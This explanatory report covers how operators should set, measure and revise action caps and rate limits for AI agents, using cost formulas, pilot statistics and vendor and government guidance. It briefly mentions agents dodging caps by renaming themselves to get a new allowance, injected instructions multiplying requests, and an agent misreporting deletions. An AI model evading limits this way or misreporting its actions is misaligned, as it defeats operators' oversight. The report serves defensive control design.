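Few operators know *p* to within a factor of ten. With *d* = $500, the best cap is zero if *p* is 0.01, the 90th percentile if *p* is 0.001, and the 99th percentile if *p* is 0.0001.

We can estimate what such errors cost from the 20 coding runs described earlier, which needed between 4 and 240 tool calls. The table gives the expected cost per run for several caps, assuming that the number of calls needed follows the same distribution as in those runs and that each call in a faulty run does $500 of damage.

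| Cap | *p* = 0.0001 | *p* = 0.001 | *p* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $121 | $121 | $120 |
| 10 | $81 | $85 | $129 |
| 20 | $68 | $77 | $166 |
| 28 | $62 | $75 | $200 |
| 60 | $48 | $75 | $345 |
| 240 | $12 | $120 | $1,200 |

In the middle column, any cap from 20 to 60 costs about the same, so the exact percentile matters little. The choice matters more in the outer columns. An operator who sets the cap at 240 when *p* is 0.01 pays $1,200 a run, while a cap of zero would have cost $120. The opposite mistake, a cap of zero when *p* is 0.0001, costs $121 instead of $12. A cap set too low never costs more than having a person review every action, but the cost of one set too high keeps growing with *p*.

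This asymmetry favors a fairly low first cap when *p* is uncertain. In all three columns, a cap of 20 is within $56 a run of the best cap. It is also a better choice than the formula's 28 when it's unclear which column applies.

The estimate of *c* also depends on what happens when a run reaches the cap. If one approval covers ten actions, each blocked action costs a tenth as much and the cap should be lower. If a stopped run loses all its value, a cost per action doesn't apply, and the operator has to calculate the total cost of each candidate cap instead. With a loss of $200 per stopped run and *p* = 0.001, the cheapest cap for these 20 runs is 28, which costs about $34 a run, compared with $40 for a cap of 20 or 60.

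### What a pilot can give

The formula turns the two costs into a percentile, and the operator then has to find out how many actions that percentile represents. A pilot, a trial with a small number of runs, gives a first answer. If the pilot runs and the next run are alike, in the sense that any order of them is equally likely, each of the *n* + 1 runs has the same chance of being the largest. The next run therefore exceeds the largest of *n* pilot runs with probability

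1/(*n* + 1).

The chance that the next run takes more actions than any earlier run is about 5% after 20 runs and 1% after 99. Ties can only lower it. These figures hold whatever the shape of the distribution, which is useful when a few runs take far more actions than the rest.

The cap can also be set below the largest pilot run. The chance that the next run exceeds the *k*-th largest of *n* pilot runs is *k*/(*n* + 1). An operator who has 20 pilot runs and wants to block at most 10% of good runs should set the cap at the second largest, since 2/21 is 9.5%. In the coding example, that is 60 calls. The sample's 90th percentile was 28 calls, but that is the third largest value, so the next run has a 14% chance of exceeding it. To block no more than 1% of good runs, the operator needs at least 99 pilot runs. With fewer, even a cap at the largest value is too low to meet that target.

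These figures are averages over many possible pilots, and the runs in a particular pilot may have been unusually short. After 20 runs, there is a 12% chance that more than a tenth of future runs will exceed the largest one seen. The rule also doesn't predict how far beyond the cap a run will go. The largest of the first 19 coding runs needed 60 actions, but the twentieth needed 240.

The assumption that runs are alike is often wrong, because the people who join a pilot tend to be keen and well trained, and may try the agent on easy work first. Twenty runs by one engineer in one afternoon are weaker evidence than 20 runs by 20 people. A pilot under a tight cap also can't show how many actions the blocked runs needed, so it is better to run the first trials in a test environment where the agent can run long without doing damage.

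An operator can learn almost nothing from a 20-run pilot about *p*, the probability that a run goes wrong. All 20 runs will be clean 98% of the time if one run in 1,000 goes wrong, and 82% of the time if one in 100 does. From 20 clean runs, the operator can estimate roughly where the 90th percentile of need lies, but can hardly tell whether the best cap is at that percentile or at zero.

### Default limits that vendors ship

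Vendors must choose a limit for customers whose agents they have never seen. GitHub's Agentic Workflows run coding agents automatically when something happens in a software project, such as a user reporting a bug. According to GitHub's *Rate Limiting Controls*, the agent can by default run for 20 minutes, start one other workflow, and assign one task to another agent and one to a bot.

GitHub says its limits of one are meant to prevent chain reactions. If a workflow could start three agents, and each of those could start three more, the fifth generation would have 243 agents. With a limit of one, each generation has a single agent. That chain could still continue forever, so the limit has to be combined with others. The software waits ten seconds between agent assignments and five between workflow starts, and users cannot turn these delays off. Issues and comments that a workflow creates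 do not trigger further workflows.

Most workflows don't need to start another, so a cap of one rarely blocks useful work and can prevent an expensive chain reaction. The 20-minute limit is harder to judge, and GitHub doesn't explain why it chose that number. In Amplifying's figures, Claude Code took 9 minutes per task with one model and 42 with another, so the default would suit the first and stop much of the second's work. GitHub's general advice is "Start with conservative limits and increase as needed," and it tells operators to watch for cancelled runs to see which limits need changing.

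GitHub also offers a limit on how often one user may trigger a workflow, and gives five runs an hour as an example. By default, the limit exempts anyone with permission to change the project's code. This makes sense when the limit is meant to stop strangers from misusing a public project, but it can also exempt an agent running with a trusted engineer's credentials, as the cleanup agent that deleted 200 jobs was. Operators worried about accidents can remove the exemption with one setting.

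Another default comes from Sanity, which sells software for managing website content. It gave every customer organization a budget of $100 a month for its AI features (*New*, 2025). The software suspends those features when an organization reaches the limit. Sanity says the budget is meant to prevent unexpected costs, and customers can change the amount in their settings.

Spending caps of this kind can usually be much looser than caps on destructive actions, because the loss is limited to the money spent. Suppose a month has a 2% chance of a runaway bill, and each dollar of blocked use would have brought the customer $2 more than it cost. The formula then gives 0.02 × 1 / (0.98 × 2), or about 1%, so the cap should be at the 99th percentile of monthly spending. A uniform $100 cap may be far above that level for a two-person company and far below it for a publisher with hundreds of editors.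 As a default, it protects customers who never open the settings page, but larger customers will soon need to raise it.

### What public bodies advise

Government guidance also favors a cautious start, but it focuses more on what an agent can access than on how many actions it can take. On 1 May, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) announced joint advice with the National Security Agency and counterpart agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026) tells organizations to begin with low-risk tasks and widen an agent's access and independence in phases, using continuous evaluation to decide when to expand its scope and when to roll it back. A person must approve high-impact actions beforehand, and the system's designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions those are.

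The agencies recommend rate limits that interrupt long-running tasks, but they give no starting numbers and no method for finding one. In general, they advise putting reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency until security practice matures, which in the formula means giving *d* more weight than *c*.

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends a gradual rollout to control exposure to risk. An organization can restrict the first phase to experienced users, a few trusted tools, or low-risk internal systems. The framework also mentions rate limits to prevent excessive tool use, and it recommends enforcing limits in software over writing them in a prompt.

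Its example of a phased start comes from GovTech, the agency that builds Singapore's digital public services. In October 2025, GovTech introduced two coding agents for its own staff only. It restricted them to systems outside critical infrastructure and didn't connect them to external tools. During that phase, GovTech built central logging and tested a controlled way to connect tools. The second phase extends the agents to other government agencies and then to contractors. These restrictions reduce the loss per action and the number of agents that can go wrong, but they don't limit what one agent may do within the permitted area. GovTech's developers could still lose a day's work if an agent rewrote the wrong files.

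*Input threats*, by the software security non-profit OWASP, comes closest to explaining how to choose a limit. It recommends basing thresholds on usage records or on the workload expected in theory. OWASP acknowledges that lower limits add security but may hurt users. Agents should have their own caps on tool calls, outbound requests and steps, with tighter caps for agents that read untrusted content.

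OWASP also suggests basing the limit on how many attempts an attack would need. If an attack takes 10,000 attempts and the limit is one a minute, the attacker needs about a week, which leaves time to notice. This method helps against someone who has to probe a system many times. It doesn't help in setting a deletion budget, because a broken filter does its damage on the first attempt.

### The argument for starting low

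The usual case for a restrictive first limit has four premises: nobody knows yet how much the agent needs; refusals are visible and fixable, while some damage is permanent; caps are easy to raise; and the agent's use under the cap will provide the evidence for raising it. If all four hold, it is better to accept a few days of inconvenience from a low limit than to risk losing a database with a high one.

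An operator can often calculate how much an agent will need. IMDA's framework describes a payroll agent at Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong. Before each monthly run, the human resources director caps the total bank transfer at the base salaries plus a margin. If salaries come to $400,000 and the margin is 5%, the software refuses anything above $420,000. This limit would block a misplaced decimal point that turned the total into $4 million, but a $15,000 error would pass. When the operator knows the workload this well, a restrictive first limit means the expected figure plus a small margin, and there is no reason to set it lower.

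In most ordinary work, refusing an action does little lasting harm. It can do more when it leaves a task half done or delays urgent work, because the lost time can't be recovered. OWASP lists emergency dispatch, medical triage, security monitoring and real-time fraud checks as cases where rate limits may do more harm than good. OWASP is discussing limits on calls to a model, but the same reasoning applies to actions.

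Suppose an agent can undo a faulty software release during an outage that costs $1,000 a minute, and a person takes 15 minutes to answer its request. Blocking that action costs $15,000 instead of $5. With *p* = 0.001 and *d* = $500, under the formula, the cap should block at most about one good run in 30,000. It makes sense to give that one action a separate, generous allowance. Raising the agent's general cap would also give it more room for everything else, including during an outage, when people are least likely to be checking.

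People put up with a cap they could raise by editing one line in a file, especially if they don't know who set it or why. In the earlier table, an operator who leaves the cap at 10 when *p* is 0.0001 pays about $69 more per run than necessary. At 5,000 runs a year, that is roughly $340,000, but no single refusal costs enough to make anyone complain. Starting low is therefore a good policy only if somebody is assigned to review the limit on a fixed date.

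The fourth premise is half true. Use below the cap shows how much ordinary runs need, but the cap hides how much the longest ones would have used. A low cap helps a little in learning how often runs go wrong, because every runaway run reaches it and produces a refusal that someone can investigate. But a very tight cap makes that refusal hard to find among refusals of good work. With *p* = 0.001, 1,000 runs produce about one refusal of a runaway, alongside about 100 refusals of good work if the cap is at the 90th percentile, or about ten if it is at the 99th.

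### The case for starting open

For actions that do little harm, Malhotra would instead let the agent act and rely on his tripwires to detect an abnormal total. A list of permitted actions is a prediction of what the agent will need, and he argues that it can be out of date before the team has seen much real behaviour.

The formula supports him when *d* is small. With *p* = 0.001, *c* = $5 and a loss *d* of $1 per action, the best cap blocks one good run in 5,000. For most agents that is close to having no cap, and the operator learns the true distribution of need much sooner than under a tight cap.

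Malhotra also disagrees less with the case for starting low than it first appears, since he still wants a cap on every write. He has good reason to, because easily fixed mistakes add up. A person can correct one mislabeled support ticket in a minute, but if an agent mislabels 50,000 overnight, correcting them takes more than 800 hours. An alert would catch this only if someone were awake to read it, so a loose cap is still necessary as a backstop.

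His approach depends on knowing which actions are low-stakes before the agent takes them. IMDA usefully distinguishes actions that can be reversed from those that can't. An agent can move a meeting it booked at the wrong time, but it can't take back an email to an outsider. An action that the software can easily reverse may also lead to something it can't, such as a contract or a sale. An operator should therefore classify an action by its consequences rather than rely on the presence of an "undo" function.

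### Where to start for each kind of action

The case for starting low and the case for starting open both hold, but for different actions:

| Kind of action | First limit |
|---|---|
| Reading and searching | No tight limit on the count, but a cap on money and time |
| Cheap changes that someone can quickly notice and reverse | A cap well above the largest pilot run, with an alert below it |
| Changes with a moderate or uncertain loss | The percentile from the formula, or lower if the failure rate is a guess |
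| Actions whose expected damage exceeds the cost of asking | Zero, with a person approving each one |
| Urgent actions that prevent a larger loss | A separate, generous allowance for those actions only |
| Starting other agents or workflows | One, unless the task needs more |

Dayos, a Singapore company that sells business automation software, sorted its internal IT requests in much this way before its agent went live, according to IMDA's framework. It scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review it. The agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. The other 40% in effect started with a cap of zero. For 30% of all requests, the agent diagnoses the problem but needs an engineer's approval to act. It does not touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

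Dayos reports lower software costs but no error rates, so the case doesn't show whether the classes were right. The automatic class looks doubtful because it includes requests for access, which Dayos regards as fully reversible. An administrator can withdraw access in seconds, but the person may already have read the files. A reviewer audits a sample of these decisions every two weeks, so a faulty agent could wrongly grant access for that long. A daily cap on grants, based on ordinary demand, would limit the number of wrong grants with little disruption.

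Approvals can also hide an unlimited budget. In Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy, another of IMDA's cases, reading files needs no approval, and permission to edit files lasts for the whole session. Once the user approves the first edit, the agent can make any number of them. This is convenient and fairly safe when a developer can reverse the edits from a saved copy. The same rule for deletions on a shared cluster would allow all 200 after one approval.

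For the cleanup agent, the limit depends on whose jobs it can delete. This example treats an hour's work as one run, with *p* = 0.001 and *c* = $5. If the agent can delete only idle jobs in its own namespace, which might cost $50 each to recreate, the formula sets the cap at the 99th percentile of hourly need. In a shared namespace where one job in 20 is a training run worth $50,000, a filter that selects jobs at random loses $2,500 per deletion on average. The cap then falls to the median, so the agent would have to ask in half of all hours. If the fault might select only training runs, the loss per deletion is $50,000 and the cap is zero unless *p* is below about one in 10,000, and no pilot of ordinary size can establish that *p* is that low.

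## Measuring legitimate usage while a limit is in force

Once an agent starts working under its first limit, usage records build up quickly, but they don't show how much the agent needed beyond the limit. Suppose the cleanup agent may delete 10 jobs an hour, with the count resetting at the start of each hour, and a person deletes any jobs the agent leaves behind. After 100 hours, the log shows fewer than 10 deletions in 70 of them and exactly 10 in the other 30. The log doesn't show whether the agent needed 10 deletions, 11 or 60 in each of those 30 hours.

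A limit caps the usage a log can record, and statisticians call such data censored. The operator can read any percentile of need up to the 70th from these 100 hours. Every higher percentile is recorded as 10, the limit, so the operator knows only that the true figure is at least 10. The recorded average is also too low. If the agent averaged 5 deletions in the 70 lighter hours, the log gives an overall average of 6.5. The true average is 8.3 if the agent needed 16 deletions in each of the other 30 hours, and 15.5 if it needed 40.

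An operator who treats such records as a measure of need may never discover that the cap is too low. Someone who wants the cap at the 95th percentile of need will find that the recorded 95th percentile is 10, the current cap, and leave it alone. Someone who sets the cap 20% above the recorded average will lower it to 7.8, which will reduce the next recorded average too. More data doesn't help. After 10,000 hours, the operator will know precisely how often the agent reaches 10, but not how far past 10 it would have gone.

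The bias is different when nobody else deletes the leftover jobs, because the agent finds them again in the next hour. Under a limit of 10 deletions an hour, an agent that needs 15 at 9:00 and 3 more at 10:00 will record 10 and then 8. Both hourly figures are wrong, but the total of 18 is right, so daily totals give the true average as long as the backlog clears each day.

### How shops deal with sales they never see

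A shop that sells out has the same problem, because it rarely knows how many more customers would have bought something. *On Implications of Demand Censoring in the Newsvendor Problem* (Besbes and Muharremoglu, 2013) gives an example in which a shop stocks 15 units, customers want 20, and the records show 15 sales. If the shop always stocks 15, no amount of sales data can reliably show whether it should stock more.

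Huh and Rusmevichientong (2009), in *A Nonparametric Asymptotic Analysis of Inventory Planning with Censored Demand*, designed ordering rules that learn from sales alone. The basic idea is to raise the stock after a sell-out and lower it when something is left over. Over *T* periods, the average cost exceeds that of a shop that knows the demand distribution by at most a constant multiple of 1/√*T*, so quadrupling the number of periods halves the bound. The method can learn because the stock level keeps changing, unlike a fixed cap. Lugosi, Markakis and Neu (2017), in *On the Hardness of Inventory Management with Censored Demand Data*, point out that when customers buy whole units, the method also needs a record of whether the shop lost any sales. Selling 10 units out of 10 doesn't show whether an eleventh customer came.

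*The Censored Newsvendor and the Optimal Acquisition of Information* shows that when a shop can't see its lost sales, the best stock level is higher than the one that minimizes the current period's expected cost. The extra stock sometimes reveals demand that the shop would otherwise have missed, which improves all its later orders. The idea takes its name from *Stalking Information* (Lariviere and Porteus, 1999). By the same reasoning, an operator should set the first cap somewhat above the level that would be best for the current period alone. GitHub instead advises starting with conservative limits, which delays the evidence that would justify raising them.

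But stocking extra usually brings little benefit. *The Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off in the Newsvendor Problem* compared the best policy with one that considers only the current period. In most of the cases it calculated, the costs differed by a fraction of a percent. The gap was significant only when the shop knew little about demand, demand varied little from period to period, and the stock often ran out. A new agent under a tight cap usually meets the first and last conditions, but its needs may vary a great deal. In the same calculations, not seeing lost sales always cost the shop much more than failing to plan for learning, which suggests better records are worth more than extra stock. Lugosi and colleagues also found that stocking extra had a negligible benefit, even when demand changes unpredictably, but they looked only at how losses grow with time and the size of the problem.

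The advice to stock more also assumes that leftover goods perish, just as an unused hourly allowance expires. When leftover goods can be kept for later periods, *Dynamic Inventory Management with Learning About the Demand Distribution and Substitution Probability* finds that the best stock level is often lower than the level that would be best for the current period alone.

Shops and operators also face different risks. An unsold newspaper costs the shop its wholesale price, while a spare deletion in the agent's budget does no harm on an ordinary day but lets a broken filter delete one more job. A generous cap is therefore a reasonable way to measure legitimate usage for actions that people can easily reverse. For deletions, an operator should first try methods that don't raise the cap.

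### Logging refusals

The safest method is to record every refusal. Suppose the log shows no refusals in six of the 30 hours at the cap. The agent needed exactly 10 deletions in each of those six hours, so their records are complete, and the operator can now read percentiles up to the 76th.

Besbes and Muharremoglu show that when demand comes in whole units, a shop with this yes-or-no record of whether it lost any sales has almost no need to experiment with higher stock. In their numerical example, counting even a small percentage of the lost sales removed most of the disadvantage of not seeing demand. The shop still has to adjust its stock in response, because a single refusal shows that a cap was too low but not by how much.

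Counting refusals can show how far an agent's needs exceed its limit, but the raw number is misleading because agents retry. Suppose an agent deletes 10 jobs and is then refused 45 times in the same hour. If those refusals concern only six jobs, the agent needed 16 deletions, not 55. The software should therefore identify each request by its action and target, such as "delete job 4127", and count it once, however often the agent repeats or rewords it.

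This count may still be too low. If an agent needs 16 deletions in an hour but gives up at the first refusal, the record shows only 11. The cleanup agent's filter lists all the jobs to delete before the agent deletes any, so the software can log the length of that list instead. A coding agent usually has no such list, because it chooses each step after seeing the result of the last one. A refused call shows only that the agent had at least one more call to make.

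### Dry runs

In a dry run, the software counts and logs what a cap would have blocked but lets it through, so the records show the full amount the agent needs. Arcjet's *How to Enforce Token and Spend Budgets on AI Agents*, a guide from a company that sells such controls, recommends this to operators who don't know where to set the cap.

The useful figure from a dry run is the total number of actions the agent took, because the number of would-be refusals is a poor predictor of what will happen once the cap is in force. If the agent deletes 16 jobs during a dry run of a cap of 10, the log will contain six would-be refusals. Under a real cap, the agent might have given up after one refusal, or kept retrying and been refused 45 times.

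Dry runs have long been normal in computer security. SELinux, which restricts what each program may do on Linux, has a permissive mode that allows forbidden operations but logs them. According to Red Hat's *Permissive Domains*, administrators writing rules for a new program once had to switch the whole machine to this mode, which put everything else on it at risk. Later versions let them switch only a single domain, or class of processes. An operator can likewise dry-run the cap on one kind of action while keeping the other caps in force.

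Websites do something similar with content security policies, which tell a browser where a page may load scripts and other material from. MDN's *Content-Security-Policy-Report-Only header* describes a version, supported by the major browsers since 2016, that reports violations without blocking anything. The site's owner can find a forgotten but legitimate script before enforcing the policy breaks the page. Stripe's *Scaling your API with rate limiters* describes how the payments company introduced request limits without disturbing existing users. According to the blogger dirtysalt's notes on the post, its advice includes launching each limiter silently at first to see which requests it would block.

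These older systems also show how a dry run can fail to produce useful data. In permissive mode, SELinux logs a repeated denial only once, according to Red Hat's *Changing SELinux to permissive mode*. That is enough for writing permission rules, but setting a budget requires knowing how often each action occurs. A report-only web policy has no effect unless the owner specifies where to send the reports.

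A dry run is unsafe for irreversible actions. If the cleanup agent's cap of 20 had been on a dry run when the filter broke, the agent would still have deleted all 200 jobs, and the log would have shown that 180 of those deletions exceeded the cap. A report-only trial adds no risk to a website that had no policy before, but running a new agent without an enforced cap does add risk.

The operator can reduce this danger by keeping a higher cap in force during the trial. AWS offers a similar option for permissions on agents' tool calls. An operator can mark a policy as log-only, and the software evaluates it alongside the active policies without enforcing it. Once the operator trusts the results, they can make the policy active. An operator could do the same with caps by enforcing a cap of 40 deletions an hour and logging what a cap of 20 would have blocked. The records would be complete up to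 40 deletions an hour, and a broken filter could delete no more than 40 jobs in that time.

If even that is too many, the agent can submit a list of the jobs it would delete, and a person can check the list and delete them. The operator still learns how many deletions the agent needs, as long as the agent's later steps don't depend on the jobs being gone.

### Raising the cap for a random share of runs

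A third method is to raise the cap occasionally. Before each hour, the software could randomly give the agent a cap of 40 instead of 10, with a one-in-ten chance. The choice has to be random because if the operator raised the cap only when somebody asked, the hours with the higher cap would be the busiest ones, and need would look greater than it is. The agent should not know which cap applies, because it might behave differently if it did.

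Kumar and Mouchtaki (2026), in *What is the Value of Censored Data?*, calculated how much a few complete observations of demand are worth to a shop. They measured worst-case regret, which is the extra cost a shop would expect compared with one that knew the demand distribution, when that distribution is the least favourable one. With 50 observations, replacing one capped observation with a complete one cut this regret by about 23.5%, and replacing five cut it by about 61%.

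In another calculation, a shop stocked 70% of the largest possible demand on 95 days and the full amount on five. It did about as well as a shop that stocked 90% on all 100 days. An operator can therefore learn almost as much from setting a high cap occasionally as from keeping a permanently higher one.

The calculation assumes that the shop knows the largest possible demand, but few operators do. It also assumes that the shop is aiming for the 80th percentile, and aiming for the 99th takes far more data. If one hour in ten has the higher cap and 30% of hours need more than 10 deletions, 100 hours will provide only about three observations above 10.

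A fault in an hour with the higher cap can delete 40 jobs, 30 more than usual. The increase averages three deletions across all faults, but the worst case is still 40, so the method suits only actions for which the operator could accept the higher cap every hour.

### The Kaplan-Meier method

Suppose the operator tries this for another 100 hours, with a cap of 10 for 90 of them and a cap of 40 for the other 10. The agent needs more than 10 deletions in 27 hours of the first group and in three of the second, where it needs 14, 18 and 35. If the operator pools the records, 97 of the 100 hours show 10 deletions or fewer, so the recorded 90th percentile is no higher than 10. Kumar and Mouchtaki found that a shop that pools data this way and treats sales as demand can make worse decisions as it adds more capped data, because the capped records outweigh the few complete ones.

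The Kaplan-Meier method avoids this by using each capped run only as evidence about need up to its cap. It comes from survival statistics, where researchers lose track of some patients before the end of a study. For each number of actions *u*, let *n<sub>u</sub>* be the number of runs known to have needed at least *u* actions, and *d<sub>u</sub>* the number that finished after exactly *u*. Then

estimated share of runs needing more than *x* = product of (1 − *d<sub>u</sub>*/*n<sub>u</sub>*) over all *u* ≤ *x*.

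The table applies this to five runs with different caps, using a small example from Kumar and Mouchtaki with the numbers multiplied by ten.

| Actions recorded | How the run ended | Runs that got this far | Estimated share needing more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Finished | 5 | 4/5 = 80% |
| 3 | Hit its cap | 4 | 80% |
| 5 | Finished | 3 | 80% × 2/3 = 53% |
| 7 | Hit its cap | 2 | 53% |
| 9 | Finished | 1 | 0% |

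The run that hit its cap at 3 actions does not change the estimate, but it drops out before the next step, so the run that finished at 5 counts as one of three instead of one of four. If capped runs are treated as finished, the median and mean are both 5 actions. The Kaplan-Meier estimates are a median of 9 and a mean of about 6.3.

In the 100 hours with two caps, 30% needed more than 10 deletions. Two of the three hours that the operator could follow above 10 needed more than 14, so the estimated share needing more than 14 is 30% × 2/3, or 20%. One of those two needed more than 18, so the estimated share needing more than 18 is 20% × 1/2, or 10%. The estimated 90th percentile is therefore 18. This estimate is rough because it rests on only three hours, but it is much better than 10.

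*Adaptive Data-Driven Inventory Control with Censored Demand Based on Kaplan-Meier Estimator* (Huh, Levi and colleagues, 2011) uses the estimator to set stock levels from sales data. The estimator cannot measure need above the highest cap. Kumar and Mouchtaki found that the results stop improving after a few tens of observations when all the data come from a single cap, because two patterns of need that differ only above the cap produce the same records.

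The method also assumes that a run's cap is unrelated to how much the run needs. If the operator gives higher caps to runs that look difficult, the runs visible above 10 will be unusually long, and the estimate will be too high. Estimating each type of task separately reduces this problem. Runs that users interrupt also have incomplete records, but they are harder to handle. People are more likely to interrupt a run that is going badly, so the runs that continue are not a fair sample.

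Two further assumptions are that the runs are independent and that the work stays the same. Both can fail, because jobs left over from one hour add to the next hour's usage, and a new model may need twice as many calls as the one it replaced.

### Separating waste from need

Even complete records include runs that went wrong. Suppose that in 97 of 100 dry-run hours the agent works properly and deletes at most 16 jobs, but in the other three a faulty filter makes it delete more than 60. The recorded 95th percentile is at most 16, but the 99th is above 60. An operator who used the 99th percentile to cover 99% of legitimate need would set the cap above 60, even though the agent never deleted more than 16 jobs in an hour when it worked properly.

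Arcjet names three common causes of unexpected bills: a loop that doesn't stop, a user who keeps calling an expensive tool, and an injected instruction that turns one request into 200. All three can look like heavy demand in a usage log.

One way to find such runs is to check whether the agent did its task. For a coding agent, the operator can see whether the tests pass. For the cleanup agent, the operator can check whether the deleted jobs were idle and whether any owner complained. But leaving out every failed run would remove the largest needs and bring back the bias of capped data, because hard tasks need more actions and fail more often, and runs that hit their cap often fail for that reason. Success also doesn't prove that every call was useful. The longest runs that Bai and colleagues studied kept viewing the same files and still succeeded about as often as others.

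Another way to measure legitimate usage is to count calls with the same tool and inputs only once if nothing has changed between them. If a run made 60 calls and 38 of them requested the same list of jobs, the operator can put the run's need at 23. Rerunning tests after an edit is not waste, because the result may be different. Checking every minute whether a build has finished may also be necessary. This method will miss a loop in which the agent changes one word of a search each time.

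Someone therefore has to read a sample of the long runs. If 5 of 20 randomly chosen long runs are waste, the 95% confidence interval for the true share is about 9% to 49%. The operator can conclude that most long runs are real work, but not much more. The sample should also include some short runs, because an agent can delete three wrong jobs in a few calls. Reviewers should note how much damage each mistake did, since the usage log doesn't record it.

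### How a visible cap changes behaviour

People who know about a cap tend to arrange their work around it. If a coding agent may make 20 calls per run, a developer can split a migration that needs 50 calls into three runs of about 17. The log then shows three short runs and no refusals, although the task needed two and a half times the cap. The operator can recover the true figure by adding up the calls from all runs of the same task. An unusual number of runs ending just below the cap suggests that people are splitting tasks. Others may stop giving the agent large tasks, which leaves no trace in the log, so the operator has to ask them.

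Agents can also distort the records. Models that can see their budget sometimes stop before finishing their work, which makes their need look smaller than it is. If an agent could get a new allowance by changing its name, as in Malhotra's example, it would appear in the log as several light users.

### When each action looks reasonable

Some waste is visible only in the total count. For example, the agent on Malhotra's team opened separate investigation threads for dozens of test failures that all showed the same error, caused by a single infrastructure fault. The hourly count of threads triggered an alert to the engineer on call.

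Checking the runs one at a time would probably not have revealed the problem. Each thread dealt with a different failed job, so no calls were identical, and each thread on its own would have looked sensible. A cap on threads could even have misled the team, because dozens of refused requests in the log, each for a different job, would have looked like strong evidence for raising the cap. When distinct refusals suddenly increase, an operator should first group them by error message to see whether they have a common cause.

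After the engineers changed the agent's instructions, the pattern recurred, and this time the agent grouped the matching failures and opened fewer redundant investigations. A cap based on the earlier records would have been too high for how the agent now worked.

Malhotra does not say where the team set the alert, but a calculation gives a starting point. Suppose the agent normally opens four threads an hour and the failures are independent. It would open 12 or more by chance in about one hour in 1,100, so an alert at 12 would give a false alarm roughly every six weeks. Real failures tend to cluster, which would make false alarms more frequent, so recorded hourly counts are a better basis for the threshold. The count should cover all the agent's sessions together. Otherwise, 12 sessions could each open three threads in an hour, 36 in all, without setting off the alert.

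## When to raise, lower or keep a limit

An operator with complete usage records can see how often a cap blocks good work. Whether to change the cap also depends on how often the agent makes mistakes and how much damage each one does, and evidence about those builds up much more slowly. A team that looks only at blocked actions will find reasons to raise its caps long before it has evidence that higher caps are safe.

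### A review in seven steps

Before the agent starts, the operator should name the person who decides and fix the date of the first review. The review can then go as follows:

1. For each kind of action, the reviewer lists the number of runs since the last change, the runs with a refusal, any incidents, and how long people took to notice them.
2. Someone reads the refused requests, or a random sample, and sorts them into needed work, waste and faults.
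3. If there has been an incident, the engineer on call should already have lowered the cap. Nobody raises it again until someone has found the cause.
4. If most refusals were waste, engineers correct the agent and leave the cap alone.
5. If most were needed work, the reviewer compares the share of good runs that the cap blocks with the share that the best-cap formula allows.
6. If the cap blocks more than that, the reviewer works out the exposure at a higher cap. The operator raises the cap only if that loss would be bearable, and by no more than half at a time.
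7. The new cap gets an expiry date, when the software restores the old one unless someone renews the change.

Limiting each increase to half the current cap is a rule of thumb. It restricts how many more actions a faulty run can take before the next review, but still lets a cap of 20 rise to 30 and then 45 in two steps.

Anyone on call should be able to lower a cap, but only the owner of what the agent could damage should be able to raise it. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) similarly describes a design in which agents gain independence one skill at a time. Promoting a skill requires evidence of competence and a recorded human authorization, but the system demotes it automatically when quality drops. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) is stricter and argues against ever raising the limit because of good performance. It proposes a ceiling fixed by the user and, for security claims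 below that ceiling, outside evidence such as an independent audit or a test that the agent cannot run on itself. Outside evidence matters most when the agent writes its own reports. For example, a cleanup agent that mistakes running jobs for idle ones would report that it had deleted only idle jobs.

### Why risk takes longer to learn than usage

The largest failure rate *p* that would still give *n* independent clean runs at least 5% of the time satisfies (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, which for more than about 30 runs gives

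*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

After *n* clean runs, an operator can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured major blood vessel. Depending on the series, the true risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100.

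The table applies the rule to a cleanup agent that runs every hour. The last column shows how precisely the same runs measure usage, assuming the agent needed more than the cap in 10% of the recorded hours.

| Clean runs | Time needed | Failure rate is below | Share of hours above the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Less than a day | 14% | 3% to 30% |
| 300 | 12.5 days | 1% | 7% to 14% |
| 3,000 | 4 months | 0.1% | 9% to 11% |
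| 30,000 | 3.4 years | 0.01% | 9.7% to 10.3% |

After two weeks, the operator knows the share of blocked hours well enough to act on it, but the failure rate could still be 1% or a hundred times lower. A shorter record leaves even more uncertainty. In *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, Taneja and Weber (2026) calculate that ten clean approvals, a common threshold for trusting an agent, can't rule out a failure rate of 25.9%. They work for a company that makes controls for AI agents, but their arithmetic is right.

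However, the 95% limit is a poor input to the best-cap formula. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautious upper limits may backfire in decisions, and recommends using all prior knowledge. After 300 clean runs, the upper limit is 1%. An operator who used it with the earlier costs of $500 per action and $5 per blocked action would set the cap at zero.

The formula minimizes an average, so it needs the average estimate of *p*. When the record is short, that estimate, and therefore the cap, depends largely on the prior, meaning what the operator believed before the runs. If similar agents have failed once in 1,000 runs, adding 300 clean runs gives an estimate of 1 in 1,300, or 0.08%, and the best cap blocks about 8% of good runs. Without such experience, two standard priors meant to express ignorance give estimates of 0.33% and 0.17% after the same 300 runs,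 and the best caps block 33% and 17% of good runs.

### When a clean record is weaker than it looks

The rule of three assumes independent runs, so an operator can't get the evidence faster by running more copies of the agent at once. If 300 copies run on the same afternoon, they all face the same conditions and reveal little about a fault that appears only when another service is down, which may happen once a month.

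The rule also counts a run as clean only if someone would have noticed a fault. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises medical researchers to ask how thoroughly and for how long a study looked for harm before they accept a report of none. If people notice only one agent fault in five, 300 runs without a reported fault put the failure rate below 5%, not below 1%. Very recent runs should not count yet, because the owners of the deleted jobs may not have looked for those jobs.

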